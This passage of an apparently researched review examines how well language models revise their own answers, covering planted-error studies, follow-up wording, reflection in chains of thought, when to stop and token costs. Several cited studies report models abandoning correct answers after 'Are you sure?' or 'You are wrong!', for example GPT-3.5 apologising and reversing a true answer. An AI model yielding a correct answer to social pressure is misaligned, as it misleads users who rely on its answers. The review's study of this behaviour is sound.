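For these models, the biggest obstacle to unaided revision is noticing errors, mainly because they flag correct work as wrong. But experiments that tell a model whether its answer is right, or where the error is, show that models would still often fail to fix the errors they noticed.

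### The same error from the model and from the user

A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, for example "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer is already in the model's reply, which the model then continues. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

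$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's turn}}$$

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

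| Planted errors | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K solutions with an error added by GPT-4.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Maths solutions with genuine errors by a language model | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

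Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large datasets of reasoning-model output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. On the GSM8K errors, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a small part of the narrowing between the two came from the model getting worse at correcting the user.

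He also compared the internal activations of two small models in the two conditions. Shifting Llama's activations towards the state they take after a user's error raised its accuracy on the GSM8K errors to as much as 31%, without changing the text. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

The 64.5% figure doesn't predict how well a plain retry will work. The model starts a new turn when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it continues a turn that may already look finished, so it is likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of its position. A retry combines the two conditions, since the error is in the model's earlier turn but the model starts a new one.

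Planted errors are also much easier to correct than real ones. Tsui took errors that small models had made and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The result also suggests that pasting an answer into a fresh chat as someone else's work would fix only a small share of its errors.

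### Errors planted partway through a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a larger model then changed a detail, such as a decimal place or an arithmetic operator. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

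In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution gives the overtime factor as 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculates an overtime rate of $15, then writes that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and corrects the rate to $12.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with and without the planted error. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

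| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

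Silver and colleagues conclude that models may correct themselves more often than people believe. This conclusion is reasonable for the two largest ordinary models, but the three smaller ones solved only about one in ten GSM8K problems after a planted error.

The two papers report similar results, although their titles seem to conflict. The five ordinary models in the table average 23% on GSM8K after a planted error, close to the 18% that Tsui measured on similar problems. Silver and colleagues treat this as evidence of an ability that others had missed. Tsui treats it as a failure because models reach 88% when the error comes from a user.

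The studies also differ in where they plant the error. Silver and colleagues plant it early in the solution, so the model has more chances to run into a contradiction with the problem as it continues. Tsui's simplest test plants a complete wrong answer, which leaves nothing to work out. In both studies the reasoning models recover much better, although QwQ's recovery seems to depend on style. It solved 66% of the GSM8K problems when the altered opening was its own and only 24% when another model had written the opening.

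Both studies rely on errors that another model inserted. Silver and colleagues warn that this may make recovery artificially easy.

### Small models that can see the right answer

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models much more help than a user could. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including some reasoning models, on maths, logic and sports questions. After each wrong answer, the researchers showed the model its reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences without giving the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

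Showing the model the correct answer is meant to set an upper bound, since a model that can't explain its mistake with the answer in front of it probably can't explain it without the answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and the reasoning models gained no more than the others. Many hints were too general or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

The result is discouraging for small models, but the 4.4-point gain is an average over all questions, including those the model had already answered correctly, so the share of errors fixed is larger. If a model started at 80%, the same gain would mean that it fixed 22% of its errors. Because the hints can't reveal the answer, the task also partly measures how well a model writes hints, and a model might understand its mistake but explain it badly. The test shows how much these models can gain from short written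 hints, so its result may not apply to other kinds of revision.

In a simpler test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and asked for another final answer. This raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average, though they didn't run it for every model and test set. The sports questions have only two possible answers, so a model told that its first answer was wrong can give the other one. Even so, the gains on these questions ranged from 0.6 to 11 points.

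### Doubt in the follow-up

Telling a model that it is wrong, or just sounding doubtful, can also make it abandon a correct answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After one "Are you sure?", accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45%. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is not part of the UK, then apologised and gave the opposite answer.

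Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, apologies fell to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. They suspect that apologizing commits the model to changing its answer. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers changed the whole follow-up, so they can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the wording.

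Newer models still have this problem. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": fixed, broken | "You are wrong!": fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7, 2 | 11, 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6, 72 | 11, 30 |
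| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10, 9 | 11, 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12, 6 | 18, 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned only 7% of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but 71% when told that it was wrong. With differences this large, results for one model and one phrase are a poor guide to results for another model or phrase. The paper doesn't specify how much reasoning each model could do before answering, which could matter a lot. It also doesn't include a neutral request for comparison.

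*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) includes that comparison. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 short factual questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then tried different follow-ups on the same first answers.

| Follow-up | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| Answer again, and change only if sure of a mistake | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
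| A challenge that names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| A challenge that names the right answer | 65 | 15 |

Most of the 15 losses in the last row are grading errors. The bare challenge corrected eight more wrong answers than the short request to answer again, but it also changed 59 more right answers to wrong ones. Expressing doubt therefore made the model change its answer more often without helping it tell which answers needed changing.

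When Tran let the model abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. Abstention therefore gives some indication of which answers are doubtful, but it is too crude to be much use for revision. Wrong answers to short factual questions are also hard to repair, because a model that hasn't learned a fact usually can't work it out. Tran's results therefore don't rule out better repair on problems that a model can recheck.

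Pressure seems less likely to make models give up right answers on such problems. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested models with plausible arguments for wrong answers and found that they changed right answers more readily in professional law and moral disputes than in mathematics.

### Self-checks inside a chain of thought

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reasoning models gain by checking their work as they reason. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and used another model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

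More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Some of this is unavoidable, since a check has nothing to fix when the first answer is right. But it seems to conflict with R1's almost complete recovery from planted errors. The likely explanation is that Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what comes after the first answer, which excludes any errors R1 corrects before reaching one.

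A training experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on chains of thought that stopped after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest chains than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. Reasoning training seems to help models reach a better first answer much more than it helps them reconsider it.

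A reasoning model has therefore already made most of the easy corrections by the time it is asked to revise. The available tests suggest that asking still helps a little, though a fresh attempt might have done just as well. In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, asking "Are you sure?" raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as Stav and colleagues' revision prompts did for Gemini Pro.

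Smaller reasoning models gained even less. The three that Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested improved by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on GSM8K when the researchers told them which of their answers were wrong. On the retry, the researchers asked only for a final answer, which may have discouraged the models from reasoning again. But a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would probably see a smaller gain.

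## Wording the follow-up: vague, specific and structured instructions

A user who wants a better second answer can simply ask for one, name a goal such as clearer prose or faster code, or give the model a procedure to follow. The wording matters most for essays, legal memos and programs, because a revision could change many things in them and the user may care about only a few. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINEBENCH* that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement.

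### Revision without hints

Their benchmark, from November 2025, has 1,000 problems in 11 fields. About half are in mathematics or statistics, and a third are in law, the humanities or the social sciences. Most of the law questions come from the California bar exam, and many of the essay questions come from South Korean universities.

Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about ten on average. The examining institutions wrote some of the checklists. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had language models draft a checklist from a reference answer, then edited it by hand. GPT-4.1 marks every answer against the checklist, and its marks matched those of human experts 90% of the time. An answer counts as complete only if it meets every item, with no partial credit. Lee and colleagues also report the average share of items met.

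The researchers tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for up to five rounds. In the follow-up for the unaided condition, they told the model to reply with a stop word if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine", and otherwise to continue refining. In the guided condition, they rewrote each unmet checklist item as an instruction and included it in the next request. All figures in the table are percentages.

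| Model | Complete answers, unaided: round 1 → round 5 | Items met, unaided: round 1 → round 5 | Complete answers, guided: round 2, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 → 31.3 | 72.5 → 71.4 | 76.4, 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 → 29.1 | 53.4 → 58.6 | 64.8, 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 → 21.8 | 67.9 → 64.2 | 76.9, 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 → 20.8 | 64.5 → 64.8 | 81.7, 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 6.9 | 46.6 → 42.0 | 44.9, 70.5 |
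| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 44.8 → 34.5 | 57.6, 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 → 1.0 | 17.9 → 11.5 | 15.9, 30.1 |

Without hints, the share of complete answers rose for 14 of the 34 models and fell for 20. The largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 2.6 points, or 26 problems. Commercial reasoning models did best, with nine of the 11 improving. All 13 models without reasoning training met a smaller share of items after revising. Llama 4 Maverick's share dropped from 47.3% to 37.5%.

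The wording of the request may have caused some of the damage. It set "absolutely nothing left to refine" as the condition for stopping, and a model that takes this literally will keep changing an answer that is already good. Models that revised for longer tended to score lower, but this doesn't show that the extra rounds hurt them, since weaker models may also be worse at deciding when to stop.

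DeepSeek-R1's first revision barely changed the share of items met (44.8% to 44.3%), but its second, in round 3, cut it to 33.7%. In that step, 19.1% of all items went from met to unmet and only 8.1% went the other way. The model's chains of thought had also shrunk by about 70% after the first answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model tries several approaches to a probability problem in round 1, but by round 3 it mostly confirms that its earlier solution is consistent.

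Law was a partial exception to the poor unaided results, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. A bar exam essay has to cover many separate issues, so a second pass may help by adding one the first missed. But there are only 142 law problems, so 7.8 points is about 11 essays. GPT-5 also showed the opposite pattern, improving in mathematics and statistics but not in law.

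### Finding the fault and fixing it

Because the guided scores are much higher, Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can refine an answer but can't identify what to fix. In a further test that allows a more precise conclusion, they showed two models the complete checklist, without marking which items the answer had already met, and asked them to revise.

| Model | No checklist, round 5 | Whole checklist, round 5 | Told which items were unmet, round 5 |
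|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

For both models, showing the model the criteria closes at least two thirds of the gap between unaided and guided revision. The rest depends on someone else checking the answer against those criteria. The main obstacle in this test is therefore missing criteria rather than overlooked mistakes. If a marker expects an essay to raise a particular objection but the question doesn't mention it, rereading the essay won't reveal the omission.

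The checklists also reveal parts of the answers. One statistics problem requires proofs or counterexamples for six statements about sequences of random variables. An item on its checklist mentions, as an example, the auxiliary sequence used in the reference proof, so a model that reads the item learns to use that sequence. Such hints are hard to avoid because the instructions for drafting the checklists encouraged items that test for specific knowledge and intermediate conclusions found in the reference answer.

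Models told only that an answer was wrong, with no clue to the repair, usually fixed few of their errors. The guided results are probably so much better because the hints contain more information, and a checklist item may describe most of the repair. The guided scores are good evidence that models can carry out a specific request, but much weaker evidence that they could fix a fault if they knew only that it was there.

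### Vague and specific requests over twelve rounds

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) directly compared the effects of different follow-up wordings. The study used 50 tasks from each of three areas, which were scientific idea generation, data science programming and difficult competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-OSS-20B (an open OpenAI model) and Llama-3.1-8B worked on each task for 12 rounds.

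Three of the requests were vague: "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The researchers also wrote two specific requests for each field. They asked for more novel or more practical ideas, and for faster or more readable code. In mathematics, they asked the model to elaborate on each step or try a different method.

The design has a serious flaw for anyone applying the results to ordinary use. From round 2 onwards, the model saw only its last answer and the request to revise it, not the original task. Javaji and colleagues did this deliberately, to stress-test whether a model can stay coherent without reminders. But the first prompt for ideas set a limit of 100 to 200 words, and the first prompt for code could include surrounding code that the solution had to fit. A model that can no longer see these requirements may break them without any error of judgement. Translations drifted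 in the same way when models revised them without the source text.

The paper also leaves unclear which wording the models received. In the body, each vague request begins by telling the model that its answer "can be better", but the appendix, which is supposed to give the exact wording, has "is good" instead. These phrases could easily have different effects, since calling a draft "bad" changed GPT-3.5's translation scores by several points.

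#### Code

The stronger models passed the most tests with their first answers. In the runs that requested speed, Claude Sonnet 4 started with a 90% pass rate. Javaji and colleagues report that pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by round 4, while the programs got longer. The table shows the average number of lines in Claude's code as a multiple of the length of its first answer.

| Request | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 12 |
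|---|---|---|---|
| Make it better | 2.5 | 26.1 | 43.7 |
| Refine it | 1.6 | 10.7 | 44.2 |
| Improve it | 2.2 | 14.8 | 24.0 |
| Maximise execution speed | 1.2 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| Maximise readability | 1.4 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

The specific requests limited the growth but didn't prevent it, and they didn't protect quality either. Under the request for speed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating of how well the size of Claude's code suited the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10.

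The missing task could account for much of the fall in pass rates. A model given a five-line snippet and asked to improve it may reasonably turn it into a general-purpose program, which then fails tests written for the snippet. In the unaided condition of RefineBench, no model's share of complete answers moved by more than 2.6 points, far less than a drop from 90% to almost zero, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Repeating the 12 rounds with the task included in every prompt would have settled the question, but Javaji and colleagues didn't run that control.

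#### Ideas

To measure how far an idea had moved, the researchers turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. If *V*(*t*) is the vector for round *t*, then

$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \frac{V(1)\cdot V(t)}{\lVert V(1)\rVert\,\lVert V(t)\rVert}$$

A drift of 0 means the embedding model detects no change of meaning since the first answer. After 12 requests for more novelty, the average drift was 0.73 for Claude, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for GPT-OSS-20B. Llama reached only 0.38 and mostly repeated itself, although its answers grew to more than 16 times their original length.

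One of Claude's runs began with the keyword "ocean currents". Its first idea was a swarm of small sensors that follow and map currents, which Gemini rated 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. By round 2 the sensors had become engineered microbes (8 and 2). In round 3 Claude proposed quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-wide mind (9 and 1), and in round 12 it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The originality rating stayed at 9 long after the text had stopped being a scientific proposal. The request mentioned only one quality, and by then nothing else in the prompt mentioned the others. When the request was for practicality instead, Claude's ideas reached near-perfect ratings for clarity and feasibility by round 8.

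#### Mathematics

The mathematics results are the most favourable, but they are hard to believe. Averaged over the five requests, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The request to elaborate gave by far the best results, with final accuracy of 76% for Claude, 74% for GPT-OSS-20B and 82% for Llama.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so a score of 82% on olympiad problems rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty would be very surprising, especially without seeing the question again. By round 12 of the same runs, only about 1% of the short phrases in Llama's answers were new, yet Javaji and colleagues report that most new correct solutions appeared in rounds 8 to 12. Both findings could be true, because a corrected answer needs only a few new words, but it is more likely that the grader, Gemini, was too lenient. Gemini graded all 12 attempts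 in a single request that also contained the correct solution, and the paper reports no check of those grades against human ones.

The three vague requests also produced different results, but the differences were inconsistent. Ideas stayed closest to their starting point with "refine it". In code, Claude's programs ended up much longer with "refine it" than with "improve it", while the reverse was true for GPT-OSS-20B. In mathematics, Llama finished at about 44% with "make it better", 34% with "improve it" and no more than 16% with "refine it". These differences are not a reason to prefer one wording, because each field had 50 tasks and the grading was doubtful.

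### Structured follow-ups

A structured follow-up gives the model a procedure instead of a goal. An early example outside translation is Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta published in 2023 to reduce false statements. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check its facts, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy its own mistakes. For questions asking for a list of people or things, precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The researchers compared the method with direct answers and other prompts, but not with a plain retry, so the result doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

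#### Restating the task

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the model analyse the task instead of criticising its answer. After its first answer, the model lists the key information and the rules, states a more general version of the problem and rewrites it as a programming problem, without solving it. It then writes a new solution from this description.

The scores in the table are average accuracy over five sets of puzzles and problems: Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24; sorting words; finding a checkmate in one move; and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. "Basic revision" is a method called Reflex, in which the model reflects on its answer and revises it. This is close to a plain retry. In the checklist method, the model writes its own yes-or-no questions about the task and revises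 whatever fails them.

| Model | First answer | Basic revision | Self-Refine | Own checklist | Restated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 29 | 36 | 32 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 72 | 70 | 49 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 63 | 61 | 45 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 32 | 32 | 26 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 22 |

Restating the task worked better than basic revision on all six models. In Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini solved 38 of the 98 puzzles on its first attempt. Basic revision corrected 8 of its wrong answers but made 22 right ones wrong, while restating the task corrected 50 and made 2 wrong. These puzzles have a few strict rules, such as using every number exactly once, and writing the rules down probably helps the model follow them. The difficulties in a translation are harder to reduce to a short list, which may be why the analysis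 in the four-step translation prompt added so little.

Of the two reasoning models, o3-mini gained only five points and DeepSeek-R1 only three. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 corrected three wrong answers but also changed three right answers to wrong ones. With test sets this small, a gain of a few points isn't reliable.

It is also unclear whether the method revises anything. The paper's algorithm passes the first answer to the model at both later steps, but the printed prompt for the new solution has places only for the description and the user's question. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the model was solving the problem again from scratch with a better description. Writing that description before any answer might then have worked just as well, with two calls instead of three. On the AIME problems, Wan and colleagues found that solving from a plain summary of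 the task worked worse, as did using the analysis prompt to produce the answer in one step. The separate, detailed description therefore does seem to help.

In RefineBench, checklists drawn from reference answers raised scores greatly, but here a checklist the model wrote for itself lowered the average for every model. One of those results probably reflects a technical failure, since o3-mini fell from 87% to exactly zero on Game of 24. In the original 2024 tests of the checklist method, which Wan and colleagues reproduce, one revision raised GPT-4o's overall score on a broader set of tasks from 55.4 to 56.2, while Self-Refine lowered it to 47.1. Writing a checklist can make a revision somewhat more systematic, but it can't supply requirements the model doesn't already know.

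#### Forcing the reflection into a format

A rigid procedure can also hinder revision. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested a form that Qwen3-8B had to fill in after each failed answer. The model had to choose one of five error types, such as a failure to find the right passage or a faulty inference, and then write a correction rule. Software blocked any next word that would have broken the format.

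On 100 questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model reached 50% accuracy when it reflected freely and 38% when it used the form. It got 23 questions right only with free reflection and 11 only with the form. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model identified the formatting of its answer as the problem, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out.

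Some of those diagnoses were right. One question asks over how many centuries people built a group of cliff dwellings, and the expected answer is "three centuries". The model answered "Three", which the grading program rejected. With free reflection, the model wrote that its phrasing might be the problem but then gave the same answer. With the form, it wrote a rule to answer "Three centuries", and passed.

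The choice of questions also favoured free reflection. Zhou selected 55 of the 100 questions because the model had already solved them through free reflection after at least one failure, so any other method would probably fail on some of them by chance. The grader compared each answer with the known one before asking for a reflection, so the model always had an oracle label. The experiment shows that a fixed list of error types can lead a small model to keep giving the same superficial explanation. Without a plain retry for comparison, it doesn't show whether either kind of reflection works better than asking again.

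### Choosing the words

A user who already knows the goal should put it in the first prompt. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that name a general goal, such as avoiding bias and stereotypes. They gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, such an instruction with the original question and again in every later round. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the instruction improved the model's score in the first round, and repeating it brought no further gain. Making toxic text less toxic took longer, with results levelling off within about six rounds on average.

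Users often see what is missing only after reading the answer. The follow-up should then list every point that matters, because models tend to neglect the points it leaves out. When Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist items, the models addressed those accurately but still struggled with the rest. The follow-up should also repeat any limits on length, format or content, especially if the user pastes the answer into a new chat that doesn't include the original task.

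If the user has no particular complaint, a neutral request that lets the model keep its answer is safer than one that implies a fault. A procedure is worth the extra calls mainly when the task has explicit rules that the model can write down and follow. For essays or advice, there is little evidence that a generic procedure works better than a plain retry.

### When to stop

One revision is a sensible default. In RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 20.8% in round 2 and stayed there, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.9% and hardly moved again. The scores held steady partly because the models stopped revising on their own, but most of the benefit or harm still came in round 2.

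Further revision can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Javaji and colleagues describe a run in which Claude had to find the smallest number from which a certain property always holds. It gave the wrong answer twice, found the right one (14) in round 3, kept it until round 6, and then switched to 15 for the remaining six rounds.

Users can spot some warning signs without an answer key. On tasks with a clear measure of success, a model that changes nearly every answer it is asked to revise, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Codenames, is probably not distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Users who plan to revise many answers can first test for this on a few questions with known answers. A high rate of change is a much weaker warning sign in translation, where a second version almost always differs from the first and is often better.

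Growing length is a useful warning in code and in any text with a length limit, but it is less informative when the user has asked for more detail. Claude's programs had more than doubled in length by round 2 with two of the three vague requests, well before the worst of the growth. A model that gives the same diagnosis twice without fixing the problem, as Qwen3-8B did with its formatting, is also unlikely to do better on a third attempt, so a fresh start is more promising.

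Comparing each new version with the original task, rather than with the previous version, also helps. In Claude's search for novelty, the change between rounds stayed at about 0.2 on the same scale as drift, so no single step looked much bigger than the others. Yet over 12 rounds the idea went from a plan for ocean sensors to a piece of surreal fiction. Keeping every version lets the user return to an earlier one, though asking the model to pick the best is risky because models' ratings of their own revisions can be biased.

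## What the extra rounds cost, and what else the same budget buys

Users who run thousands of texts through a provider's API pay for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes. In a second round, they pay for the model to read its first answer as well as write a new one. The same money could instead buy several fresh attempts, or one attempt by a better model.

### Counting the tokens

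Suppose the source has *S* tokens, each answer has *L* tokens, and the user repeats the source in every request, as Wu and colleagues did. In round *t*, the model reads *t* copies of the source and *t* − 1 earlier answers. Leaving out the instructions, the totals for *n* rounds are

$$\text{input} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[tS + (t-1)L\bigr] = S\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + L\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{output} = nL$$

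A 150-word English text has about 200 tokens, and its translation might have 250. The model would then read 850 tokens and write 500 over two rounds, and read 3,500 and write 1,000 over four. Output grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but input grows roughly with its square. Over thirty rounds, the model would write 7,500 tokens and read more than 200,000.

The four-step translation prompt needs a separate calculation, because its first call writes an analysis instead of a translation. If the analysis has *A* tokens, the four calls in Wu and colleagues' version read *S*, 2*S* + *A*, 2*S* + *A* + *L*, and 3*S* + *A* + 4*L* tokens. The last call is the longest because the proofreading prompt repeats the source and both translations, which are already in the conversation. The totals are

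$$\text{input} = 8S + 3A + 5L, \qquad \text{output} = A + 3L$$

Assuming the analysis is 300 tokens long, the model reads 3,750 tokens and writes 1,050. The original version proofreads in a new conversation and reads only 2,550 tokens.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs the same (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). The table applies these prices to 1,000 texts.

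| Method | Calls per text | Tokens read per text | Tokens written per text | Price for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate once | 1 | 200 | 250 | $2.90 |
| One retry | 2 | 850 | 500 | $6.70 |
| Four independent translations | 4 | 800 | 1,000 | $11.60 |
| Three retries | 4 | 3,500 | 1,000 | $17.00 |
| Four-step prompt | 4 | 3,750 | 1,050 | $18.00 |

OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on all three models on its list, so the cost ratios between the methods are the same for each model. Every extra 100 tokens of analysis adds $1.60 to the last row. Counting the instructions would widen the gap between the last two rows a little, since the drafting prompt alone has more than 100 words and the retry request has fewer than 30.

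### The price of a point

Each figure below is a method's extra cost over translating once, divided by the points it gained in Wu and colleagues' average COMET-22 scores for documents. The scores come from older models and the prices from a newer one, so the figures are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One retry | $1.82 | $2.47 |
| Three retries | $5.60 | $10.68 |
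| Four-step prompt | $8.16 | $9.56 |

Each point gained through the four-step prompt uses about four times as much of the budget as a point gained through one retry. With the original version, which uses less, it still takes more than three times as much.

Someone who has already decided on one retry needs to know how much further improvement costs. On Gemini, replacing the retry with the four-step prompt adds $11.30 per 1,000 texts. It raises the COMET score by a negligible 0.04 points and the XCOMET score by half a point. On GPT-4o-mini, the same change lowers both scores.

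Even the four-step prompt costs less than two cents per text, so for someone translating a single page, waiting time and quality matter far more than price.

### Caching, waiting and hidden reasoning

Prompt caching lets a provider keep its processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. For GPT-6.1 Sol, storing text this way costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10 per million. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and at most 10% of the normal price for each reuse.

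Caching saves little on translation. Three retries would cost about $14.10 per 1,000 texts instead of $17.00, because more than half of the bill is for output, which caching doesn't make cheaper. Providers have usually required a minimum prompt length for caching, often around 1,000 tokens, and the prompts in the early rounds of a short translation don't reach it.

Caching saves more when the model writes a short answer about a long document. If a model reads a 50,000-token report and writes a 500-token answer, four rounds cost about 42 cents without caching and 16 cents with it. Caching also lowers the cost of independent attempts, since they all start from the same report.

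Caching can't remove the wait between rounds, because a revision can't start until the previous answer is finished. Independent attempts can run at the same time. At 100 tokens per second, four rounds of 250 tokens take ten seconds, while four translations of the same length generated simultaneously take two and a half.

Reasoning models add a cost that the user may not see, because providers charge for the chain of thought as output. OpenAI explains that a higher reasoning effort changes the number of tokens a model uses, but not the price per token. If Sol thinks for 1,000 tokens before every answer, translating 1,000 texts once costs $12.90 instead of $2.90, and translating them with a retry costs $26.70 instead of $6.70. The cost then depends mostly on how long the model thinks and very little on the conversation history.

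The effort setting can affect cost more than an extra round does. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the drawing cost 2.4 cents at high effort and 13.7 cents at maximum effort. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, it cost 11.6 and 88.7 cents. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results with fewer output tokens. Astra's drawing cost less than its predecessor's at high effort, by more than the price cut explains, but 40% more at maximum effort. One drawing per setting is weak evidence about average costs, but these results show how hard it is to predict a bill from the price per token.

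### Voting and debate

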